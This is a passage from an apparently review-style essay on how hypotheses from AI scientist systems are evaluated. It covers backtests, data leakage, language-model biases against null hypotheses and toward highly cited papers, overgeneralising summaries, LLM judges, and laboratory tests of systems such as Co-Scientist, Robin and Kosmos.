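| Schizophrenia | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Autism | 0.71 | 0.67 |

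Predictions of this kind are often correct, but Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2012) point out in *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* that they are generic, because a gene already known to have many functions is a good guess for almost any other. A researcher who wants to know what is specific to Parkinson's disease learns little from a list of genes that would be the same for autism.

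Comparing a network's score with the scores of shuffled networks can separate the two kinds of success. Gillis and Pavlidis made 1,000 random networks in which each gene kept its number of links. For one group of genes, the real network's AUC was 0.67, and fewer than one random network in 1,000 did as well. For another group, the AUC was 0.78, but about 35 random networks in 1,000 matched it. The first result is therefore stronger evidence that the particular links mattered, even though its AUC was lower.

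In Zietz and colleagues' test on protein interactions, four of five common link-prediction measures did better on the real network than on shuffled ones, so the real links carried some information that shuffling removed. That information may come from a small part of the network. Gillis and Pavlidis (2012) found in *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule* that a very few links typically held most of the information about gene function, and that those links were a poor guide to the rest.

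### Predicting scientists instead of nature

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, found that a program predicts discoveries better if it models the scientists who might make them. Earlier programs used only the content of papers. Sourati and Evans also included each paper's authors in their network, so a material and a property could be close together because the same people, or their collaborators, had worked on both. This improved predictions of discoveries by up to 400%, especially where few papers existed.

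Who has worked with whom is a fact about scientists, and it doesn't alter how a material behaves. If adding it greatly improves a backtest score, the score must partly measure which hypotheses people are in a position to think of and test. Suppose journals publish only positive results. If s is the chance that somebody tests a hypothesis and t is the chance that it is true, then with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate,

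chance of a hit = s × (0.8t + 0.05(1 − t))

A fashionable hypothesis with a 50% chance of being tested and a 5% chance of being true has a 4.4% chance of a hit. An obscure hypothesis with a 1% chance of being tested and a 50% chance of being true has a 0.4% chance. Choosing the fashionable hypothesis therefore gives a program a higher expected score, even though the obscure one is ten times as likely to be true.

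A backtest score is still some evidence of truth. If two hypotheses are equally likely to be tested, the one more likely to be true is also more likely to become a hit. Experts may also gather around promising questions, in which case their positions carry some information about nature. But the formula shows why we can't compare scores without knowing how much of the difference comes from s.

Sourati and Evans also ran their method in reverse to find what they call "alien" hypotheses, plausible ones that few scientists were in a position to reach. These would score low on an ordinary backtest by design, so they needed other evidence, such as theoretical calculations of a material's properties. A backtest rewards hypotheses that scientists later published on their own, which is nearly the opposite of what a hypothesis generator should produce if its purpose is to find what people would otherwise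 miss.

### When the model has already read the answers

A backtest also requires that the program has not seen the later papers. Tyagin and Safro (2024) note in *Dyport* that some attempts to rediscover Swanson's findings used programs trained on papers published after the discovery, which turns hypothesis generation into information retrieval. This mistake, called leakage, is easy to avoid with a program that learns only from a chosen set of papers, but much harder with a language model.

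Suppose a developer gives a language model papers from before 2015 and asks it for hypotheses, but the model's training included text up to 2025. The model may propose a discovery from 2018 because its training text described that discovery. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2015 doesn't remove what it learned. An AI scientist system that searches the web can also retrieve the answer unless the developer restricts the search by date.

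The safest remedy is to score the model only on discoveries made after its training data ends, but this leaves little time for hits to appear. If Preiss and Stevenson's hits had arrived evenly over their ten years, a six-month backtest would have found about 10,700 of the 213,193 hits, and precision would have fallen to 0.008%. A system that proposes only thirty hypotheses would probably get no hits, however good the hypotheses were.

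Publication dates can mislead too. Kostoff and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported work on curcumin, a compound in turmeric, in a conference abstract in April 2002 and in a full paper that December. Training data that ended between those dates would have included the result before the full paper appeared. A developer could also train a new model only on old text, but that model may be much weaker than the system the developer wants to measure.

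Developers can look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on discoveries from just before and just after its training ends. Some decline is normal. Tyagin and Safro trained several programs on papers up to 2015, and all of them gradually got worse at predicting links from 2016 to 2022. A sudden drop at the end of the training period would be much more suspicious.

### The case for backtests

Backtests are still useful because they can score millions of hypotheses without an expert reading any of them, and because they make it hard for a developer to pick a few flattering examples. A later paper is also some evidence that a hypothesis is true, though the robotic experiments discussed earlier suggest that this evidence is often weak. Moreau thinks journals should require backtests for now, while researchers build large collections of expert-checked discoveries.

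Dyport, a newer benchmark, is meant to fix some of the faults. Tyagin and Safro keep a pair only if it appears in both an expert-maintained database and a PubMed abstract, which should exclude pairs such as Ebola and burnout. They also score each pair's importance by averaging its rank on six measures, including how much the pair helps to predict the next links in the network, how different the two concepts' neighbourhoods are, and how often papers mention and cite the pair.

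In one test, Tyagin and Safro trained programs on papers up to 2015, scored them on links from 2016, and used data up to 2022 to judge which links had become important. The programs had to distinguish each real pair from ten decoys, made by replacing one concept with another of the same type. Important links were harder to predict, and the gap was especially large for programs that generally did well. A program with a good average score can therefore still do poorly on the links that matter most. Scores also varied by subject. On links from 2016 to 2022, their own program, AGATHA, reached an AUC of 0.92 for pairs of organic chemicals, 0.68 for pairs of a disease and a gene, and 0.60 for pairs of genes.

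Dyport is a clear improvement on counting every co-occurrence, but it does not remove attention bias, because mentions and citations also measure attention. The claim about beta amyloid in muscle disease, which Greenberg traced through hundreds of papers, would score well on both. The decoys also match the real pair in type of concept but not in number of links, so a program could reject many of them just because they are less famous. Choosing decoys with similar numbers of links would make the test fairer.

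### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would compare backtest scores with the results of experiments on pairs that researchers did not choose themselves. Developers would freeze several programs at the same date and take a random sample of each program's top-ranked hypotheses. They would match each one with a low-ranked pair that has similar numbers of links. Laboratories would test every pair, including those that no later paper mentions, and report every result.

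If a program's top-ranked pairs held up more often than the comparison pairs, its ranking would contain information about nature, beyond how well known the paired items are. If the programs with the best backtest scores also did best in the laboratory, developers could use backtests as a substitute for experiments. If the programs ranked differently on backtests and in the laboratory, developers should stop using backtest scores as evidence that hypotheses are true, though funders could still use them to forecast where research is going.

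Each program would need about 435 top-ranked pairs and as many comparison pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 10% from one of 5%. Testing them would cost about $240,000 per program, at the $278 per test that Roper and colleagues estimate for their robot. A first version could be much cheaper for drugs and gene expression, because the L1000 robots have already tested thousands of compounds, whether or not anyone had published on their effects.

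## Whether language models add bias of their own

The robotic experiments measured errors that were already in the literature. Critics such as Chauhan claim that language models enlarge those errors at each stage of an AI scientist system, but the multipliers behind that claim are assumptions. Other researchers who tested individual stages found that models add biases, though these vary a lot between models and are not always the ones critics describe.

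### Hypotheses that predict no effect

The largest of these studies, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), looks at the hypotheses themselves. It started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each preprint's hypotheses and, separately, its background and research question. The researchers then gave only the background and question to 26 models from eight companies, and asked each model for as many hypotheses as the preprint contained.

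They then counted "substantive" null hypotheses, which predict no effect, relationship or difference. They didn't count the formal null that accompanies every statistical test, because the researcher usually expects it to be wrong. One question was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that the mix wouldn't change those feelings, because party loyalty is part of a stable identity. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing content would make people warmer towards the other side, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan they were at the start.

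Human authors proposed a substantive null in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. The table gives results from a random sample of 10,000 papers.

| Source | Type | Papers with at least one null hypothesis, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Non-reasoning | 33 |
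| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Non-reasoning | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 5 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 2 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 1 |

Classifier errors could substantially change counts this small. The classifier that identified the nulls was 99.5% accurate on its training examples. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of papers, it would produce 50 false nulls per 10,000, about half the human total. The near-zero counts for some models suggest that false alarms are much rarer than that, at least for text written by models.

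Whether this counts as amplification depends on how we measure it. The median model in the sample proposed a null for about 8 papers in 10,000, so the share of papers with only positive hypotheses rises by less than one percentage point, from 99.0% to 99.9%. The odds rise by a factor of 13, from 96:1 to about 1,250:1.

The practical harm is probably smaller than the factor of 13 suggests, because researchers can find a null result without having hypothesized one. If a model predicts that feeds change partisan feelings, a good experiment can still show that they don't. The harm comes when nobody proposes that an effect might be absent, so nobody designs a study large enough to show its absence.

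The human figure is also an imperfect standard. The authors wrote their preprints after seeing their results, so some may have "predicted" no effect because they had found none. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors also draw on preliminary results and experience that the models don't receive.

### Why models rarely propose nulls

One explanation Bao and colleagues tested was that the models had too little information. They gave the models each paper's introduction, and then its review of related work as well, after removing sentences that gave away the hypothesis. This made little difference. The largest change was for Gemma 3 12B, which went from 32 nulls per 10,000 papers to 52 with the fullest input, and that change was not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. A research agent that could search the web proposed a null for one paper in 10,000.

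The models might also have seen some of the papers in training, so Bao and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 journal articles published in 2026 for which they could find no preprint. Humans proposed a null in about 1.0% of these, and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

Bao and colleagues also considered post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. A model might learn at this stage that "A has no effect on B" is an unwelcome answer. They compared three small models before and after instruction tuning, which reduced the number of nulls by 71% in Qwen3-4B and 91% in Ministral-3B but increased it by 3% in OLMo-3-7B. They conclude, fairly, that there is no consistent pattern, but the two large drops suggest that post-training matters for some models.

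The remaining explanation is the original training text, which contains few null results because journals publish few of them. Bao and colleagues think this is possible but did not test it directly.

The prompt may also have contributed. It asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", and a model that has learned what journals accept might avoid null hypotheses when asked for "publishable" ones. Bao and colleagues doubt that asking models to say "no" more often would be enough, but their evidence comes from a different task, in which models acting as judges barely widened their range of scores when encouraged to use the extremes. An easy test would be to ask for at least one null hypothesis per question.

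### Fewer nulls in published papers

Bao and colleagues also looked for null statements in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but then it fell, especially in medicine.

This trend is consistent with AI steering researchers away from null results. But it could also come from the surge in formulaic papers that use public health surveys and nearly always report an association, even if no model ever suggested a hypothesis. AI editing is a less likely cause, because the rate of null statements did not change when Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

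### Reasoning models propose more varied hypotheses

Bao and colleagues found that non-reasoning models generated closely similar hypotheses for a given paper, which partly supports the common worry that models will all produce the same hypotheses. The hypotheses were as similar between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced much more varied hypotheses. Bao and colleagues converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for the background and question, and measured how widely the results spread. The spread was significantly wider for reasoning models than for non-reasoning ones, and did not differ significantly from that of human authors.

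This is good evidence against the claim that language models must narrow the range of hypotheses. Reasoning doesn't lead models to propose more null hypotheses, though. In the sample of 10,000 papers, all six reasoning systems proposed a null for five papers or fewer, and only GPT-4o of the twelve non-reasoning models proposed so few. Five of the six reasoning systems came from OpenAI, whose other models also proposed few nulls, so something other than reasoning may explain the low rate.

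None of the 26 models dates from 2026, and Bao and colleagues gave each one attempt. An AI scientist system that generates, criticises and rewrites its hypotheses might do better.

### Which papers models cite

A model that mostly suggests famous papers could miss neglected ones that contradict them. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references for each without a search tool. About 43% of the roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a paper in their database. Of those, about 90% were among the top 10% most cited for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

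Some of this is probably because famous papers appear many times in the training text, so the model can recall their titles correctly but is more likely to invent a paper when it tries to recall an obscure one. The suggested references were about as relevant to each paper as its actual ones, and fewer were to the authors' own earlier work. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that other research has found biases by gender, ethnicity and country to be weaker in models' citations than in human ones, or even slightly corrected.

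The preference for famous papers persists in somewhat newer models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini. The real papers they cited had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in those fields. But people also cite famous papers more than typical ones, so Algaba and colleagues' comparison with human reference lists is fairer.

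An AI scientist system usually searches for papers rather than recalling them from memory, but it still has to choose which ones to cite. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, isolated that choice using 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts. Each of eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, was given 30 randomly chosen papers at a time and wrote a short review or position piece citing at most ten. Each model did this 120 times.

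Random choice would have given the 12 most-cited papers 15.6% of a model's citations, but they received between 23% and 30%. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times. The models' choices also agreed, nearly as strongly between companies as within them. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration. So if AI scientist systems from three companies all cite the same paper, this is much weaker support than three independent choices would be.

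Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the sets, and their pooled choices were about as evenly spread as random ones. The models could share a preference because some abstracts describe better or more relevant research, so this result doesn't show that they chose badly. One person also completed 41 of the 53 sets, so the comparison may not represent experts in general.

Two other results are more encouraging. In trial runs without the ten-citation limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism, so a system that can cite everything relevant may avoid much of the problem. Alemohammad and colleagues also tested what happens when models read one another's output, which Chauhan expects to compound the bias. They added each round's model-written papers to the pool until only 120 of its 1,440 papers, or 8.3%, were real. The real papers still received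 15.6% of citations, nearly twice their share, and the models' preferences did not weaken or strengthen over the rounds.

None of these experiments measured whether models avoid null results. A preference for highly cited papers would lead them to do so in a literature like the one Greenberg studied. But in a field where a failed replication became famous, as with ego depletion, the same preference could help a model find it.

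Chauhan points out that a system can't discount a retracted paper if the text it receives doesn't mention the retraction. This is likely when a model relies on training text from before the retraction, or on an old copy of the paper. Searching for a current version would help only if the system also retrieves the retraction notice.

### Summaries that are broader than the papers

Once a system has retrieved a paper, it often works from a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models and looked for three ways in which a summary can claim more than its source:

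- It drops a limit on who the finding covers, for example by turning a result about the patients in a trial into a statement about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When Llama 3.3 70B summarised them, 89 of its summaries did, an increase of 69 percentage points. Across different prompts, the increase ranged from 26 to 73 points for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. For the Claude models, the change ranged from −1 to 20 points, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

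Most of the models did worse when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies. DeepSeek's increase in broad conclusions went from 26 points to 67, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Reducing the randomness of the output worked better, cutting the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in the models where Peters and Chin-Yee could adjust it. They also found that when three OpenAI and DeepSeek models summarized full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as when medical experts did.

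Some of the broader statements are more serious than others. One paper reported that coffee "did not" cause significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not". That change would mislead few readers. Another paper reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it "safe and effective", which is a stronger claim.

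This bias differs from the one Chauhan describes, in which mixed evidence becomes a positive story. The coffee summary is broader than its source but still reports a null result. Broad summaries are especially risky for the ABC model because they leave out the conditions under which a link holds. A link found in adolescents and another in elderly patients may seem to form one chain when the summaries mention neither group.

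Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, so their percentages may not apply to current models. Since models of the same period differed so much, developers of an AI scientist system would need to test the model they use.

### Language models as judges

AI scientist systems often use one copy of a model to choose among hypotheses written by another. To see how well such choices match expert judgment, Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 authors to each rate five machine-generated hypotheses based on their own paper's question. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, an author rated how novel, feasible, and likely to be true a hypothesis was, and how willing they were to pursue it.

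The model judges' scores correlated with the authors' scores at 0.35 or below, and so explained at most 12% of the variation in them. The judges' scores clustered just above the middle of the scale, so the judges rarely rejected anything outright.

The judges also rated machine hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the machine hypotheses an average of 6.7 out of 9 and the human ones 4.4, while DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine hypotheses 7.3 and the human ones 6.2. The two kinds scored about the same on feasibility and probability of being true. The novelty gap may be a bias towards machine-written text, but the authors rated only the machine hypotheses, so there are no expert ratings of both kinds to compare it with.

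Judges did better when they compared two hypotheses directly. The best judge agreed with the author's preference 59–61% of the time, about as often as two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed (61%), though reviewing finished papers is a different task. This result gives some support to systems like Co-Scientist, which rank hypotheses through simulated debates. However, the judges' choices were unstable when Bao and colleagues reworded the question in logically equivalent ways.

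Running more debates helps only if the errors are independent. If a judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 independent comparisons would be right about 85% of the time. If the judge repeats the same mistakes in every comparison, the vote is still right only 60% of the time.

Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the experts' ratings. Its judgments of novelty matched biologists' 69% of the time, better than any existing judge. But expert ratings don't measure whether a hypothesis is true, and nobody tested these hypotheses in a laboratory. The experts also knew that a machine had written them. They were most willing to pursue hypotheses they already considered probable, and novelty mattered much less to them, so a model trained to match their preferences could steer a system towards obvious hypotheses.

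### How to measure amplification directly

A direct test would use topics for which researchers know of every study, including the unpublished ones. The antidepressant trials are a good example, since the FDA considered 50% of them positive but 81% of the published ones look positive. Researchers could give an AI scientist system the complete record in some runs and only the published papers in others, and ask each time how often the drugs worked.

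The difference between the two answers would show how much bias the system inherits from missing results. To find out how much it adds, researchers would compare each answer with the papers it received:

amplification = odds of success in the system's answer ÷ odds of success in its papers

Suppose the system answers 60% when given the complete record. The odds in its answer are 1.5 and the odds in the papers are about 1, so the amplification is about 1.5. If it answers 81% when given the published papers, the amplification is 1, so the system passes on the literature's bias without adding to it. A value below 1 means the system partly corrects the bias.

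Researchers could also measure each stage separately. For example, they could replace the system's summaries with the original papers and see whether the amplification falls. They would need to disguise the drugs' names, since the models were probably trained on text about these trials. They would also need to repeat the test on many topics. To distinguish a 60% rate of "promising" answers from a 50% rate, they would need about 390 topics per version of the system. Scientists should receive the same sets of papers, because people may amplify the bias too.

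Such a test covers only the papers a system reads while it works. To measure the effect of its training text, researchers could train two small models on identical collections, except that one collection would include null results and the other would replace them with positive results of the same length. If the model trained with the null results proposed many more null hypotheses, that would support the explanation that Bao and colleagues left untested.

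## How hypotheses from AI scientist systems have fared in tests

Biases in papers and language models would matter less if the resulting hypotheses held up in tests, and several from AI scientist systems have. On 19 May 2026, the journal Nature published papers reporting laboratory results for two of the best-known systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about both, says that the treatments the systems suggested still need preclinical and clinical testing.

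The strength of the evidence from a successful laboratory test depends on how many hypotheses the researchers tested, who chose them, and whether the successful one had already been published.

### Co-Scientist on leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues ran three rounds of tests on acute myeloid leukaemia. In the first, described earlier, oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's thirty top-ranked drugs, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. One of them, binimetinib, inhibited three of four leukaemia cell lines, at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But an earlier clinical trial had found that binimetinib did little on its own for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but the cell experiments don't test whether it would help them.

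In the second round, they asked for drugs with no preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. The table gives the concentration that halved growth in each cell line, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemia control | 180 |
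| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at lower doses than it harms other cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the KG-1a cell line, where KIRA6 worked at a dose 18 times lower than in the control. In two of the other lines, however, it required about five and ten times the control dose. They suggest that KIRA6 works best against leukaemias made up of primitive, stem-like cells. This is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so it is a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

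The two drugs that "failed" may also deserve another look, because the paper shows their results only in MOLM-13, the cell line in which KIRA6 did worst. If the researchers had tested KIRA6 only in that line, it might have looked like a failure too.

The KIRA6 hypothesis was also only partly new. Other researchers had already studied the compound's target, the protein IRE1α, in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist found that work and rated the hypothesis as moderately novel.

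The third round tested seven drug combinations in two cell lines. Two combinations were synergistic in both lines, four in only one line, and one in neither. A combination is synergistic if the drugs have a larger effect together than their separate effects would predict. Without a comparison group of randomly chosen combinations, it is hard to tell how much of this success was due to Co-Scientist.

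### Liver fibrosis and bacterial gene transfer

Co-Scientist also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis (scarring). Experts selected three top-ranked targets, all proteins that help control which genes are active. Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced scarring in organoids, which are miniature livers grown from human cells, and did not poison the cells. One of the drugs was vorinostat, which regulators had already approved to treat a cancer.

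Critics objected that the vorinostat hypothesis wasn't new, because researchers had been studying drugs of the same type against liver fibrosis for years. If they are right, the hypothesis belongs partly under "already known", but that doesn't make the organoid result wrong.

The work on gene transfer has led to a similar dispute. Some pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had found, but not yet published, how the same cf-PICI gets into very different species. Its shells attach to tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets them enter a wider range of hosts. The team gave Co-Scientist the question with a little background, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer.

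However, Penadés's group had already reported in 2023 that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails come from many kinds of phage, which would explain the wide range of hosts. That is a much smaller inference than working out the whole mechanism. Kostoff made the same kind of objection to Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis.

The result is still good evidence that Co-Scientist can reach a true hypothesis before anyone has published it. It is weaker evidence that the system finds things scientists would miss, since scientists had found this one first. The test also used a single question, chosen by people who knew the answer, and a system that answered one such question in five correctly would have a 20% chance of passing.

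### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin's developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Ghareeb and colleagues report that it reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms of the disease and chose one to target. A layer of cells behind the retina clears away waste by swallowing it, and Robin proposed using drugs to make these cells swallow more. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and listed thirty candidate drugs.

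The researchers tested the top five drugs, and one, Y-27632, worked. Robin then analysed the results and proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that inhibits the same enzyme as Y-27632. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives the number tested in the first round as ten rather than five, so the total is either 15 or 20.

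The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis, but only 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the same experiment. Analysts have to decide which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that such choices can affect the conclusions.

The cells swallowed fluorescent beads, which the researchers used because they were available. Robin had suggested giving the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which they clear as waste in the eye. In the ABC model, A is ripasudil, B is swallowing by these cells and C is the disease. The experiment tested a version of the link from A to B, while the link from B to C still rests on published papers.

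Parts of the idea were already in print. Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helped cells from human donors swallow more, and other researchers had suggested drugs of this type for the "wet" form of macular degeneration. In *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (2020), Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already screened drugs for their ability to increase swallowing by these cells. Ghareeb and colleagues claim that using ripasudil and similar drugs to treat the dry form by increasing swallowing is new.

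In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, responds to people who called the idea obvious in retrospect by saying that "everyone can debate how obvious it was", but that it would help patients in the end. Usefulness is a fair standard for a treatment, but nobody can yet say whether this one meets it. According to Rodriques and colleagues, the Nature version adds tests in primary human cells and a second proposal, an experimental drug called KL001 that acts on the cells' internal clock. To their knowledge, nobody had suggested that mechanism before, so it may be the more original proposal.

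### Kosmos and its developers' figures

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset as well as a question. It runs for up to 12 hours, repeatedly analysing the data, searching for papers and proposing hypotheses. It reads about 1,500 papers per run on average, then writes three or four reports.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The paper gives the results as percentages, from which readers can calculate the counts.

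| Basis of the statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Published papers | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

New hypotheses depend mostly on the third kind of statement, which was the least reliable. Only 19 of these were checked, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable even when they aren't, and their evaluators found that it often made claims that were too strong.

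A typical discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy, about five would be wrong. Some errors would not affect the conclusion, but a reader has to find the errors to know which ones matter.

The paper presents seven discoveries. Three reproduce findings that humans had already made, two add support for existing findings, one is a new method of analysis, and one is a new explanation for why certain brain cells are vulnerable in ageing. Human collaborators supplied the datasets and the questions.

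The reproductions are less impressive than some of the statistics suggest. In one, Kosmos analysed data from the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates for 15 molecules almost perfectly matched those of the original researchers (R² = 0.998). Both analyses used the same measurements, so the match shows that Kosmos can do the calculation, but not that the finding would hold in other mice.

The brain-cell discovery had a better test. Kosmos proposed that ageing brain cells lose proteins that normally keep an "eat me" signal off their surface, so the brain's immune cells remove these ageing cells. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern of gene activity in mouse data from another research group, though the changes were smaller, and a similar trend in human patients. This supports the association, but an experiment that changes the proteins would be needed to show that their absence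 causes the cell loss.

### An audit of Kosmos using random genes

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) gave Kosmos three problems in radiation biology and checked four of its claims, comparing each with a null model built from random genes. This comparison is useful because the expression levels of genes often rise and fall together, so thousands of other genes may share a correlation that looks impressive.

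For a claim that one gene predicts how cells respond to radiation, the method works as follows:

1. Measure the gene's activity in each cell line before radiation and the strength of the response afterwards, and calculate the correlation between them.
2. Do the same for 10,000 genes picked at random from the same data.
3. Count the share of random genes whose correlation is at least as strong, in either direction. This share is the empirical p-value.

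For claims about a group of genes, they used random groups of the same size.

| Claim | Data | Result | Empirical p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation switches on one set of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | r = 0.70 | 0.0039 |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation switches off another set | The same 16 lines | r = 0.23 | 0.341 |
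| A 12-gene signature predicts when prostate cancer returns | 248 patients | c-index 0.613 | 0.0166 |
| | | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 0.374 |
| Activity of DNA-repair genes predicts the response of genes controlled by the protein p53 | 4 cell lines | ρ = −0.40 | 0.756 |

CDO1 did better than all but 39 of 10,000 random genes, while about a third of the random genes did as well as OGT. Nusrat and Nusrat count the claim about CDO1 as supported and the one about OGT as unsupported.

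The 12-gene signature shows why the null model matters. Its hazard ratio has p = 0.007 in an ordinary significance test, but 37% of random 12-gene signatures had a hazard ratio at least as far from 1, perhaps because many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing. The signature did better on the c-index, the chance of correctly ordering two patients by when their cancer returns. Only 1.7% of random signatures did as well on this measure. Nusrat and Nusrat call the result ambiguous. The c-index may be the fairer measure, because the hazard ratio is per unit of gene activity, and a signature that varies little between patients can have a large ratio without predicting much.

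They describe the last hypothesis as refuted, which their data can't show. With four cell lines, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to order one measurement relative to the other. Two of these give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative. So even a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided p-value of

2 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.083

and could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the 24 orders, 18 give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, or 75%. The random gene sets gave 75.6%, almost exactly what shuffling four items would produce. The data could neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis, so the right verdict is "untested". A study with an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would need about 30 cell lines. Kosmos was still wrong to present this result as a discovery.

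The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks, because the audit reused the data that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos chose CDO1 because it stood out in these data, it would stand out again when the same data were checked. If the dataset contains 20,000 genes, about 78 of them correlate with the response as strongly as CDO1 does. Confounding is possible too, because the genes that radiation switched on were especially responsive in one subtype of breast cancer, and CDO1 may be more active in that subtype. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their tests cannot establish causation and that new datasets would be better.

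### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its new biology laboratory had found a previously unknown group of enzymes using agents that run its Claude model. The agents had "only high-level direction" from scientists, according to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026). The enzymes come with repeated stretches of DNA, like those that led researchers to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that around 950 agents took part and that the company's experts don't know what the enzyme system does.

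This kind of discovery depends less on published claims, because the agents searched DNA sequences. Bias in the journals doesn't affect whether a stretch of DNA is repeated. A hypothesis about the repeat's function would be easier to get wrong.

The dispute is over whether Claude made the finding independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a University of Copenhagen scientist's objection that he and his colleagues had been giving Claude their unpublished results and that Anthropic's finding matched them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the controversy was still going on two weeks after the announcement. A match doesn't prove that Claude's finding came from the Copenhagen results, since two groups searching similar data could find the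 same thing. If it did, the enzymes would be just as real, but the case would be much weaker evidence of what Claude can find by itself. The concern resembles leakage in a backtest, except that the possible source is unpublished work, which no search of the literature would reveal.

### When the system runs the test

Some systems test hypotheses themselves and write up the results, so the reliability of the test matters as much as that of the hypothesis. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this stage in *Into the Unknown*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished ideas for following up their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 using only computation, producing 135 papers.

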